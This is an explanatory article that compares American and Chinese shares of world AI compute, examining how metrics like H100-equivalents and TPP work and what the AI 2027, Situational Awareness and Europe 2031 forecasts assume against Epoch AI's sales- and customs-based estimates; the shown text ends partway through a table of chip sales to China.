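# US and Chinese shares of world AI compute: what short-timeline AGI scenarios assume and what has been measured

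## What does a country's share of world AI compute measure?

AI compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. American companies own most of it, and Chinese companies are a distant second. The future gap between them is a main input to several forecasts in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, arrives before 2030. The best known is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which a leading American company and a Chinese national effort race each other. *AI 2027* gives a figure for each side's compute. Other researchers have since tried to measure the same thing from sales figures and customs records, but "China's share" can mean several quantities, which can differ by a factor of two or more.

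### AI chips, and why a scenario counts them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend line are examples. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models and hardware.

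Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using a huge body of data, which for the largest models occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks. Running the trained model, called inference, takes additional computation for every answer. So a company's chips limit both how large a model it can train and how many copies of that model it can run.

Compute is so important in *AI 2027* because it determines how many copies of an AI can run. In *Compute Forecast*, the supplement behind the scenario's hardware numbers, Dean (2025) expects the leading company at the end of 2027 to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6 percent of its compute. Another 35 percent goes to research experiments. If AIs do the AI research, a rival with a tenth of the compute and equally good software can run a tenth as many researchers and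 experiments. Its progress would be slower, though probably by less than a factor of ten, since research rarely scales in proportion to effort. A scenario about two rival countries therefore needs a figure for each country's compute.

A country's share combines the compute of many firms, but a race between two projects depends on how much compute each project can get. If a country has 12 percent of the world's compute and puts all of it into one project, that project could nearly keep up with a company that has 15 percent, even if the company's home country has 70 percent in total.

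### H100-equivalents and TPP

Chip counts are a poor measure of compute because chips differ so much in speed. In its report on Huawei's prospects, Epoch AI expects the company to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's output would be about a quarter of Nvidia's by chip count but less than 4 percent by computing power.

Analysts get round this with the H100-equivalent (H100e), which states a chip's rated speed as a multiple of that of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure. An 8-bit operation uses numbers that are eight binary digits long. Shorter numbers are less precise, but chips process them faster.

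US export controls rely on a similar measure. These rules require companies to get a government licence before shipping listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the aim is to restrict China's military modernisation.

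The rules grade chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Halving the bit length roughly doubles the speed, so TPP is usually about the same whichever format is used. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 15,832, or 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 15,824. Dean rounds this to 15,800 and defines the H100e directly in terms of TPP.

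Here is the conversion for the H100, for the B200 from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, and for the Ascend 950DT, which Huawei has slated for the last quarter of 2026:

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia B200 | 9,000 | 4 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 | 0.5 |

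The B200's speed comes from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* and the Ascend's from Epoch AI's Huawei report. On these figures, 100,000 Ascend 950DTs count as about 50,000 H100e, the same as about 22,000 B200s. That makes a B200 equal to about 2.3 H100s. Dean puts it at 2.5 because he starts from rounded 16-bit speeds, and differences of that size are normal.

The speed of Huawei's older chips is harder to estimate. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) found published 16-bit speeds for the Ascend 910B ranging from 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, and no published 8-bit speed for its successor, the 910C. They assumed that the 910C's 8-bit speed is about twice its 16-bit speed. They estimate the roughly 800,000 Ascends of 2025 at 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 450,000 to 620,000.

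### What rated speed leaves out

An H100e figure is based on the arithmetic speed in a chip's specification sheet and leaves out, among other things, the speed of its memory. A model generating text has to read its stored weights from memory repeatedly, and the arithmetic units are often idle until the weights arrive. Nvidia's H200 has the same rated arithmetic speed as the H100 and so counts as one H100e, but it moves 4.8 terabytes a second to and from memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. The Ascend 950DT has half the H100's arithmetic speed but moves 4 terabytes a second.

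The choice of metric can change a comparison quite a lot. Epoch AI modelled Huawei's 2028 output on the assumption that it uses only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory beside the processor in most leading AI chips). That output came to about 1 percent of Nvidia's in operations per second and 3.2 percent in memory bandwidth. American regulators no longer rely on processing performance alone. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) opens case-by-case licensing for China only to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

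Networking matters because a large training run is spread over thousands of chips, which sit idle while they wait for data from each other. Huawei may do better at networking than its chip specifications suggest. One of its systems joins 384 chips in a single high-speed network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei is arguably most competitive.

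Differences in software have the opposite effect. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which each chip in one Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (word fragments) a second under one serving program and 9,228, nearly five times as many, under another on the same hardware. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and it went back to Nvidia. Overall, Epoch AI judges that Huawei's chips probably deliver less in practice than their H100e figure implies.

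All of these factors affect utilisation, the fraction of its rated speed that a chip achieves. Dean assumes 40 percent for training. If every country achieved 40 percent, utilisation would not affect any country's share. But if a country has 10 percent of the world's rated compute and runs it at 30 percent utilisation while everyone else achieves 40 percent, it does only 7.7 percent of the work.

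A count in gigawatts has a different bias. It overstates the share of a country with older chips, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. The B200 does roughly three times as much per watt as Nvidia's A100 of 2020. Suppose one country has 90 units of compute on B200s and another has 10 units on A100s. If each B200 unit draws one unit of power, the first country draws 90 and the second draws 30, so the second has 10 percent of the operations per second but uses 25 percent of the electricity. Gigawatts are still a convenient unit for comparing countries, since developers often announce data centres by their power supply. In Dean's model the average power behind each H100e falls from 1.3 kilowatts in 2023 to 0.55 in 2027, so the same number of gigawatts represents more compute in later years, even within one country. The comparison also depends on whether a source counts the power drawn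 by the chips alone or by the whole building, which draws about twice as much.

### Installed stock and new capacity

The installed stock is all the AI compute accumulated by a given date. New capacity is what the world adds in one period, such as a year. A country's share of the stock can stay well above its share of new capacity for a while, because the chips it bought earlier still count toward the stock.

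How long this lasts depends on growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth in new capacity at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Suppose the stock grows at the same pace from 100 units, that a country holds 20 of them, and that a ban then cuts its share of new chips from 20 percent to 5 percent overnight:

| | World stock | Country's stock | Share of that year's new chips | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
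| Before the ban | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| One year after | 250 | 27.5 | 5% | 11% |
| Two years after | 625 | 46 | 5% | 7.4% |
| Three years after | 1,563 | 93 | 5% | 6.0% |

After one year the country still has 11 percent of the world stock, more than double its share of new chips. The gap between the two shares starts at 15 percentage points and shrinks by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the world stock grew only 1.5 times a year, the country would still have nearly 12 percent after two years. With 2.5-fold growth, the country's own stock more than quadruples in three years, so its share can fall sharply while its compute grows substantially.

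Estimates based on sales also exceed the amount of compute in operation. Epoch AI counts most chips when the vendor records the revenue, but they may not be installed until weeks or months later. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a three-month delay would leave the working stock about a fifth smaller than the delivered stock. A delay common to all countries would have little effect on their shares, but a longer delay in one country would lower that country's share.

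### Ownership, location and use

Suppose an American cloud company builds a data centre in Malaysia and rents all of it to a Chinese AI developer. The compute counts towards the US ownership share because an American company holds the chips. It counts towards Malaysia's location share because the chips are there, and towards China's use share because they run a Chinese developer's work.

Suppose Chinese companies own and use a tenth of the world's compute, all of it in China, and also use a foreign-owned data centre abroad that holds another tenth. China's share is then 10 percent by ownership, 10 percent by location and 20 percent by use.

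Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts compute by owner. It assigns rented compute to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic are counted as owning almost none of the chips they depend on. "China" means companies based in the People's Republic, not the Chinese state. The count omits chips physically smuggled into China in breach of US rules, although a complete count by any of the three methods would include them as Chinese.

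Export controls affect the three shares to different degrees. The 2023 rule applies to location and, in part, to ownership. It gives exports to many destinations outside China a presumption of approval, unless the buyer's parent company is headquartered in China. Chinese customers may generally rent cloud compute outside China, subject to end-use restrictions and checks against sanctions lists, according to Epoch AI's study of smuggling.

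For a scenario about a race in AI research, use share is probably the most relevant measure, since experiments run equally well on rented chips. But access to rented chips is less secure. The US government could order an American cloud company to cut off a Chinese tenant far more easily than it could switch off chips in Inner Mongolia, so ownership and location matter more in a scenario where relations break down.

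Published figures for China's share vary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5 percent of the stock by ownership at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate, which counts compute by location, is that about 10 percent of the compute added since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts 15 percent of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers in China, with the caveat that many of these machines are open to remote users elsewhere. The figures also cover different dates and sets of machines, so the differences between them don't isolate the effect of smuggling or any other factor. Use is the hardest to observe. Epoch AI's count of compute by user, described in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), covers leading AI developers rather than countries. Dean had to estimate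 China's share of use by assuming that much of the compute owned in the "rest of the world" stood in Malaysia and Singapore and probably served China. He added about half of that "rest of the world" compute to what China's four largest technology companies own.

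## What shares do the short-timeline scenarios assume?

The 12 percent of world AI compute that *AI 2027* gives China is the share China uses. Dean estimated it by forecasting the world's total stock of AI compute, dividing that among owners, and then estimating who uses it. He calls these forecasts uncertain but informed, and largely independent of how fast AI improves in the scenario. He is much less confident in his later estimates of how a leading company uses its chips, which he calls a best guess.

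### The world total

Dean expects the installed stock to grow from 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 100 million at the end of 2027, a factor of about 2.25 a year. In his model, each year chips do 1.35 times as much arithmetic per unit of silicon area as the year before, and manufacturers produce 1.65 times as much silicon area for AI chips. The product is 2.23, which he rounds up to 2.25.

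| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the average new chip (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area produced (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Compute produced (millions of H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| World stock at year-end (millions of H100e) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

The compute produced each year is the chips' efficiency multiplied by their total area. In 2025, for example, 9 million H100-sized chips at 1.22 times the H100's efficiency come to 11 million H100e. The stock is roughly the sum of all the compute the world has produced so far. The 2.25 figure is strictly the growth rate of annual output, but the stock grows at nearly the same rate, because the newest chips make up most of it when output more than doubles every year.

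The 1.35 figure is a historical trend from Epoch AI. As a check, Dean compares the H100 with Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which he expects to be six times as fast and in wide use in 2027. Rubin has about 2.4 times as much silicon area, so speed per unit of area rises 2.5-fold over three years, or by a factor of 1.36 a year.

Dean based the 1.65 on the tightest bottleneck in manufacturing. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had spare capacity, since AI chips took up at most 3 percent of its two leading production lines in 2023. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor, were in shorter supply. Capacity for both grew about 2.5-fold in 2024, and suppliers planned only about 1.6-fold annual growth after that. Dean expected them to beat those plans and double their capacity each year. But newer chips are harder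 to make, so he divided by 1.2 and got roughly 1.65.

Very little of the total depends on AI speeding up chip design. Dean's efficiency figure for 2027 is 2.4, rather than the 2.2 that the trend alone would give, because he expects AI companies to be automating some of their chip design by then. At 2.2, the world would make 55 million H100e in 2027 instead of 60 million, and the stock would end the year at about 95 million.

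The model doesn't project Chinese factories separately, which matters more for China's share. Dean bases it mainly on TSMC and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, and expects the rest of the market to follow similar trends. But Chinese factories lack the most advanced lithography machines, among other limits. If TSMC and SK Hynix expand faster than Dean expected and China gets no more of their output, the world total rises and China's share falls.

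### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Dean next divides the stock among its owners. He doesn't state Amazon's share for 2024, so the figure here is what remains after subtracting everyone else:

| Owner | Share, end of 2024 | Share, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 13% | 18% |
| Google | 21% | 18% |
| Amazon | 16% | 18% |
| Meta | 12% | 9% |
| xAI | 2% | 9% |
| Leading AI company's own data centres | – | 6% |
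| Other US owners | 18% | 9% |
| **All US owners** | **82%** | **87%** |
| China's four largest technology companies | 9% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 9% | 5% |

The four Chinese companies are ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Their share falls by only one percentage point because Dean expects China to produce more of its own chips, though about three years behind Nvidia's in quality, and export controls to stay poorly enforced. He uses five American companies' spending on AI servers to estimate how much compute they added in 2024 and 2025, but he doesn't show a similar calculation for the Chinese companies, so it's hard to tell how reliable the 9 percent figure is.

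The 5 percent left for the rest of the world in 2027 has to cover Europe, the Gulf states, Japan, India and all other countries. It also has to cover Chinese owners outside the big four, such as DeepSeek, because Dean's list has no other category for them.

Dean estimates use from ownership by adding half of the "rest of the world" compute to the big four's share. For 2024, this gives 13.5 percent (9 plus 4.5), which he reports as 14. For 2027, it gives 10.5 percent (8 plus 2.5), but he reports about 13.

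Dean doesn't explain the difference. Counting all of the "rest of the world" compute as China's would give exactly 13 percent. Adding another 2.5 percentage points for smuggled chips would give the same figure, and he expects significant smuggling to Chinese companies outside the big four. If the world had 100 million H100e, that addition would be 2.5 million H100e, more than a quarter of the world's stock at the end of 2024.

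Dean summarizes China's share as roughly constant at around 12 percent, although his figures for use are 14 and 13 percent. The assumed share is probably best read as between 10 and 14 percent.

### What a constant share requires

Because the world stock grows so fast, China would have to add compute quickly just to hold a constant share. More than 90 percent of the compute in Dean's 2027 stock comes from chips made after 2024, so the chips China bought earlier add little to its 2027 share. To keep 12 percent, China's stock would have to rise from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 2.2 million in 2025, 4.8 million in 2026 and 12 million in 2027. The increase in 2027 alone would be 7.2 million H100e, or 85 percent of the world stock at the end of 2024.

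Dean's figures for 2025 are hard to reconcile with China keeping a 12 percent share. In his estimates, five American companies add 9.7 million H100e that year, out of world production of 11 million. China would need 1.1 million of the remaining 1.3 million to keep its share, which would leave 0.2 million for all smaller American cloud companies and all other countries. Perhaps the estimates for the five companies, which he derived from their announced spending, are too high relative to his world total. But if they are right, China's share should have fallen in the first year of the forecast.

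### Chips below the threshold

Dean counts a chip as AI-relevant only if its TPP is at least 4,000 and its TPP per square millimetre of silicon is at least 4. He set this threshold just below Nvidia's A100, so that any chip at least a quarter as efficient as the H100 would count.

The H20, which Nvidia cut down to sell in China under US export rules, appears to fall short of the TPP requirement in Dean's definition. Its rated speed is usually given as 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368. Huawei's Ascend 910B meets the requirement even at its lowest published speed of 280 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 4,480. Taken literally, the definition counts Huawei's chips but excludes the ones Nvidia was legally selling in China in 2024.

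An H20 is about 0.15 H100e, so a million of them would be 150,000 H100e. Adding these to both China's stock and the world's would modestly raise China's share at the end of 2024, from 14 percent to about 15.5 percent. By the end of 2027, the same million H20s would be less than 0.2 percent of the world stock.

It's unclear whether Dean left the H20s out in practice, because he doesn't break down China's stock by chip. He mentions the A800 and H800, earlier Nvidia chips for the Chinese market, among 2023 shipments.

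### Pooling China's compute in one project

In *AI 2027*, China's total compute matters less than the amount it puts into a single AGI project. Dean expects China to devote 90 percent of its compute to AGI development by the end of 2027, under one national effort. Since Dean projects that China will have 13 percent of world compute, about 12 percent of the world total would go to its AGI work. The scenario also uses the figure of 12 percent, but for China's entire share.

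Dean gives two inconsistent starting points for this project. In one passage, China devotes 20 percent of its compute to AGI in late 2024, which comes to 3 percent of the world's compute. In another, the figures are 40 percent and 2 percent. Only the first pair is consistent with China having 14 percent of the world's compute, because 20 percent of 14 is 2.8, while 40 percent is 5.6.

The starting point affects how much of China's rise comes from reassigning chips it already had, but not the figure for 2027. If China's AGI work starts at 3 percent of world compute, its share quadruples in three years and its compute grows nearly 50-fold, from about 250,000 H100e to 12 million, which would be faster than the 40-fold growth Dean projects for the leading American company. If it starts at 5.6 percent, its share only doubles.

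In Dean's scenario, the leading American company uses 15 to 20 percent of the world's compute by the end of 2027, and the Chinese project has 60 to 80 percent as much. The project gets that close mostly because China pools its compute. If China still devoted only 20 percent of its compute to AGI, the project would have 2.6 percent of the world's compute, less than a fifth of the American company's share. Assuming that China has 10.5 percent of the world's compute instead of 13 would make much less difference, leaving the pooled project with about 9.5 percent.

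*AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In its mid-2026 entry, China's leadership begins to nationalise AI research and merges the country's best researchers into a collective led by a fictional company, DeepCent. The collective already uses almost half of China's AI compute, and over 80 percent of new chips go to a mega-datacentre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. That site has 40 percent of China's compute by February 2027 and about 70 percent by the end of the year. With China holding 12 percent of the world's compute, the site would then hold more than 8 percent of the world total.

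In the same entry, China maintains its 12 percent by smuggling banned Taiwanese chips, buying older ones, and making its own chips about three years behind the frontier. The entry doesn't list renting chips abroad, although Dean's estimate of China's use share reaches 14 percent only by counting data centres in Malaysia and Singapore. China's government can't move rented chips from Malaysia to Tianwan. If a few percentage points of China's 12 or 13 percent are rented, the stock it can nationalise is smaller than the scenario implies, and it would be harder to pool 90 percent of the total.

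### A second split from the same group

Some readers thought the scenario underrated China. In reply, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Why America Wins* that the United States had 75 percent of advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15 percent and the rest of the world 10 percent, and it expected those shares to stay about the same through 2027. It assumed that China would pool 10 of its 15 percentage points in one national project. That project is nearly as large as Dean's, but here China has more compute in total and pools two thirds of it instead of nine tenths.

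The group gives two figures to support a steady gap, but together they suggest that the gap would widen slightly. It estimates that export controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, and it cites public reports that these companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies. A quarter of the spending at 1.6 times the price buys less than a sixth as much compute, and China starts with a fifth as much as the United States. This calculation is crude, and public reports of spending may not include smuggled chips, so it doesn't rule out a constant share.

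The AI Futures Project also notes that a survey of over 500 AI supercomputers agreed with its split. The survey is apparently *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which puts the United States at about 75 percent of performance and China at 15 percent. Those shares are based on where the machines are located, while Dean's 14 percent is based on use, so the similarity between 15 and 14 percent could be a coincidence.

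The group considers its constant share generous to China because it assumes that the United States will keep enforcing its controls poorly, and tighter enforcement would lower the share. The group expects domestic production to help China little before 2028. It thinks China could make significant amounts of its own chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States also restricts the equipment and components that Chinese factories need.

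### If power is the limit

In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner also expected AGI around 2027. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that China could build larger training clusters than the United States if its government decided to compete. The chapter gives no figure for China's present or future share of world compute.

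He writes that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could already make chips with a 7-nanometre process, the generation used for Nvidia's A100. Huawei's Ascend 910B, made with that process, performed about as well as an A100 and cost about $17,000. Nvidia's H100 was perhaps three times as fast and sold for $20,000 to $25,000, so China was paying two to three times as much for the same performance.

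Aschenbrenner thinks China could afford this because manufacturing the GPUs is a small part of the cost of a data centre. He estimates that making a GPU, including its memory and packaging, costs less than 20 percent of Nvidia's price, and that GPUs are 50 to 60 percent of a data centre's cost. On those figures, manufacturing is at most 12 percent of the total, and tripling its cost would make the data centre at most 24 percent more expensive.

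Apart from the question of price, China also has to be able to make enough chips. Aschenbrenner calls how many 7-nanometre chips it can make a critical open question, and sees a reasonable chance of large-scale production within a few years. He suggests China could use all its 7-nanometre capacity for AI chips and import the other chips it needs. He also notes that Huawei's chips still used Western high-bandwidth memory, so even a large supply of Chinese processors would have depended on foreign memory.

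If China can get enough chips, Aschenbrenner expects electricity to be the main limit. He imagines a trillion-dollar training cluster that draws 100 gigawatts. In the previous decade, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity barely grew. So China could plausibly build the largest clusters first.

Aschenbrenner and Dean disagree about which input will run short. Dean forecasts that all the world's AI data centres will need 62 gigawatts at the end of 2027, less than two thirds of what Aschenbrenner's single cluster would draw. About 50 of those gigawatts would be in the United States, around 3.5 percent of the country's projected power capacity. At that scale, a shortage of chips would limit China long before a shortage of electricity limited the United States. The AI Futures Project makes the same argument, but says that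 power would favour China more if the critical period came in the 2030s. Aschenbrenner's case for a Chinese lead depends on clusters far larger than those in Dean's forecast, and on China having enough chips to fill them.

Aschenbrenner's case also depends on algorithms. He thinks Western laboratories' better algorithms could soon be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but he expects China to steal them unless the laboratories improve their security. His warning would therefore still apply if China never caught up in chips.

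### *Europe 2031* and an unpublished revision

*Europe 2031*, a June 2026 scenario about Europe's position in AI, includes a compute forecast by Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues (2026). They measure compute in gigawatts and expect the world's AI data centres to grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031.

Juijn and colleagues forecast slower growth than the AI Futures Project did in April 2025, when it projected 435 gigawatts by 2030. They expect a shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features on advanced chips, to slow growth from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold. They expect roughly 700 of these machines to exist by 2031 and estimate that these could support 390 to 430 gigawatts of new AI compute from 2026 onwards if half of their capacity went to AI chips. Their forecast of about 370 gigawatts is slightly below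 that range.

They put China's share of world AI compute at about 11 percent now and 15 percent in 2031. China's compute would grow from a little over 3 gigawatts to about 55. The 15 percent figure relies on forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, so it isn't independent support for that group's earlier figures.

They made their own estimate for Europe from a database of existing and announced data centres. Europe's share rises from 5 percent to 8 percent in 2028, then falls to slightly above 5 percent in 2031. The rest of the world outside the United States and China has about 11 percent that year, which leaves a little under 70 percent for the United States.

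In the scenario's epilogue, Europe builds much more AI compute and reaches 15 percent of the world total by 2031. Juijn and colleagues assume that the world total stays the same, because manufacturers are already making nearly as many chips as they can. Europe gains about 9 percentage points from the United States but only 1.5 from China, since China is moving to its own chips and would compete less for American ones.

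These shares are defined in different ways. Europe's figure covers data centres in Europe, whoever owns them, while China's starting figure comes from Epoch AI's count of Chinese-owned compute.

What appears to be an earlier draft of the *Europe 2031* forecast gives more detail on the AI Futures Project's forthcoming numbers. According to the draft, the group puts 87 percent of AI compute in the United States in 2026, 11 percent in China and about 2 percent elsewhere. By the end of the decade, the group expects the American share to fall to 84 percent and China's to rise to nearly 16 percent, leaving almost nothing for other countries. The draft rejects that last part because it puts Europe's share alone at about 5 percent.

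The published forecast still has China's share rising to about 15 percent, but it omits the 87/11/2 split, which the draft had attributed to projections for a future scenario called "AI 2030". In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released a different work, *Plan A*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes as a wish list and a positive vision, not another prediction. The split is therefore second-hand and a weak basis for saying that the group has revised its view of China.

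It is also unclear whether the split counts compute by owner or by location, and in what unit. The 87 percent matches Dean's total for American owners in 2027, which suggests it counts by owner, and a 2 percent share for everyone else would be very low if it counted data centres by location. The draft treats China's 11 percent as plausible because Epoch AI's count for Chinese owners is 11.5 percent in gigawatts. That comparison works only if the AI Futures Project was also counting in gigawatts. Its 2025 forecast measured shares in H100e, and in that unit Epoch AI's figure for Chinese owners is about 5 percent.

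## What do independent estimates find?

Nobody keeps a public register of the world's AI chips, so researchers estimate each country's share from known computing sites, chip companies' accounts or customs records. Their figures for China range from just over 5 percent to about 15 percent. The lowest figure covers only chips that Chinese companies bought legally, including Huawei's. The highest figure comes from a small sample of known sites and is probably too high.

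### Known AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published by Pilz and colleagues in April 2025, estimates that about 75 percent of AI supercomputer performance is located in the United States and 15 percent in China. Pilz and colleagues added up the rated performance of about 500 AI supercomputers, which are large groups of AI chips that work as one system. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, so the split is reliable only if the missing systems are spread across countries in the same way as the known ones.

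Uneven disclosure could distort China's figure a lot. Suppose the known systems add up to 100 units of compute, 15 of them in China, and that the survey found 15 percent of all the compute outside China. There would then be about 567 units outside China, and China's true share would depend on how much of its compute the survey found:

| Portion of China's compute that the survey found | China's actual compute | China's actual share |
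|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 200 | 26% |
| 15% | 100 | 15% |
| 30% | 50 | 8% |

Chinese companies have some reason not to disclose their computing capacity, especially if they hold chips that US rules forbid them to have. The Federal Reserve (2026) charted Epoch AI's data on AI clusters through July 2025 and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, since they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

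A survey that undercounts China's compute can still overstate China's share of the world total. American cloud companies have very large fleets of chips and don't have to announce how many each building holds. If a survey misses a larger fraction of their chips than of China's, its estimate of China's share will be too high.

Comparing individual sites avoids this problem, though it can't give a national share. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* listed an estimate that a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

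### From revenue to chip counts

Sales figures cover much more of the world's compute than lists of known sites do. Most chip companies don't publish how many AI chips they sell, but Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how it splits this revenue among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to estimate the number of chips.

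For example, H20 sales can be estimated by dividing revenue by price. Nvidia's compute revenue from February 2024 to January 2025 was $102.3 billion, and about 13 percent of it, or $13.3 billion, came from the H20. Press reports put the price between $10,000 and $15,000. At Epoch AI's central price of about $12,200, Nvidia sold 1.09 million H20s. In the next quarter it sold another $4.6 billion worth at about $11,400 each, or 400,000 more chips. The total is about 1.5 million H20s, or 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

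Price is the weakest part of the calculation. At $10,000 per chip, the first year's sales would be 1.3 million H20s, and at $15,000 they would be 0.9 million. Epoch AI says most of its 90 percent intervals for individual chips span about a factor of two.

Legal chip sales to China are among the easier ones to count. US rules led Nvidia to design separate chips for Chinese customers, so Epoch AI can usually tell where a chip went from its model. For an H100 or B200, Epoch AI has to work out the owner from other evidence.

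Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped, outside China, 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and 3 million of the later Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million for the same shipments. If a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100e, the model's total is 10.7 million H100e and Huang's is 11.5 million. The model would then be about 7 percent too low, and China's true share slightly smaller than the estimate.

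Counting Google's chips takes an extra step because Google buys them through the chip designer Broadcom and doesn't disclose how many it buys. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's accounts, and the price per chip from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin.

The estimates for Amazon are the least certain. You and colleagues started from two data centre campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic, which have about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips between them. They assumed that these were about half of all Trainium2 chips, which gave a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. About 1.5 Trainium2 chips equal one H100e, so the range is 1.3 million to 2 million H100e. The difference between the two ends is more than half of all the compute that Epoch AI assigns to Chinese companies. But the world total is so large that using either end of the range instead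 of the middle would change China's share by less than 0.1 percentage points.

An error in the estimate of Huawei's sales would have more effect. Huawei doesn't publish its sales either, so You and colleagues combined estimates from outside analysts. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips, most of them the newer 910C. The research firm Bernstein expected 700,000, split equally between the 910B and the 910C. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000, though it may have counted only chips made entirely within China. You and colleagues mostly followed SemiAnalysis because its work was more detailed. Using Bernstein's numbers instead would lower the estimate of Huawei's 2025 output from 530,000 H100e to about 400,000 and China's estimated share of the world stock by about 0.6 percentage points.

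### Why the world totals differ

A country's share also depends on the world total, and published figures for that total differ. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports more than 15 million H100e, based on the first sales data, published on 8 January 2026. Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* gives 17.1 million, and Epoch AI's May 2026 newsletter gives about 20 million. Epoch AI's ownership data imply the same total of about 20 million for the end of 2025, since they put Google's 5 million H100e at roughly 25 percent of the world's compute.

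Most of the difference probably comes from the dates the data cover. The January release used Nvidia revenue data through October 2025, while the ownership data run to the end of December. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would grow from 15 million to 17.1 million in about six weeks and to 20 million in three months. Stanford's number may well be Epoch AI's data at an intermediate date. Revisions to the estimates could also account for some of the difference.

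Even the slower growth since 2024, about 2.5-fold a year, can distort a country's share if its figure and the world total come from different months. For example, 1.1 million H100e is 7.3 percent of 15 million but 5.5 percent of 20 million.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) attributes the chips sold to the companies that own them. It draws on the sales data, company disclosures, outside analysts, companies' capital spending and Epoch AI's own research into large data centres.

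At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent.

The 71 percent leaves out some American companies, such as xAI and CoreWeave. They are grouped with owners in all other countries, and that group holds about another 24 percent, so the American ownership share is somewhere between 71 and 95 percent.

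It's possible to rebuild China's figure approximately from the number of chips sold. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in a newsletter about China and technology, lists China's legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD, mostly using Epoch AI's data. Here they are with the estimates for Huawei:

| Chip | Number sold to Chinese customers | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
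| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,500 |
| Huawei Ascend, 2024 | 450,000 | 180,000 |
| Huawei Ascend, 2025 | 800,000 | 530,000 |
| **Total** | **3.0 million** | **1.11 million** |

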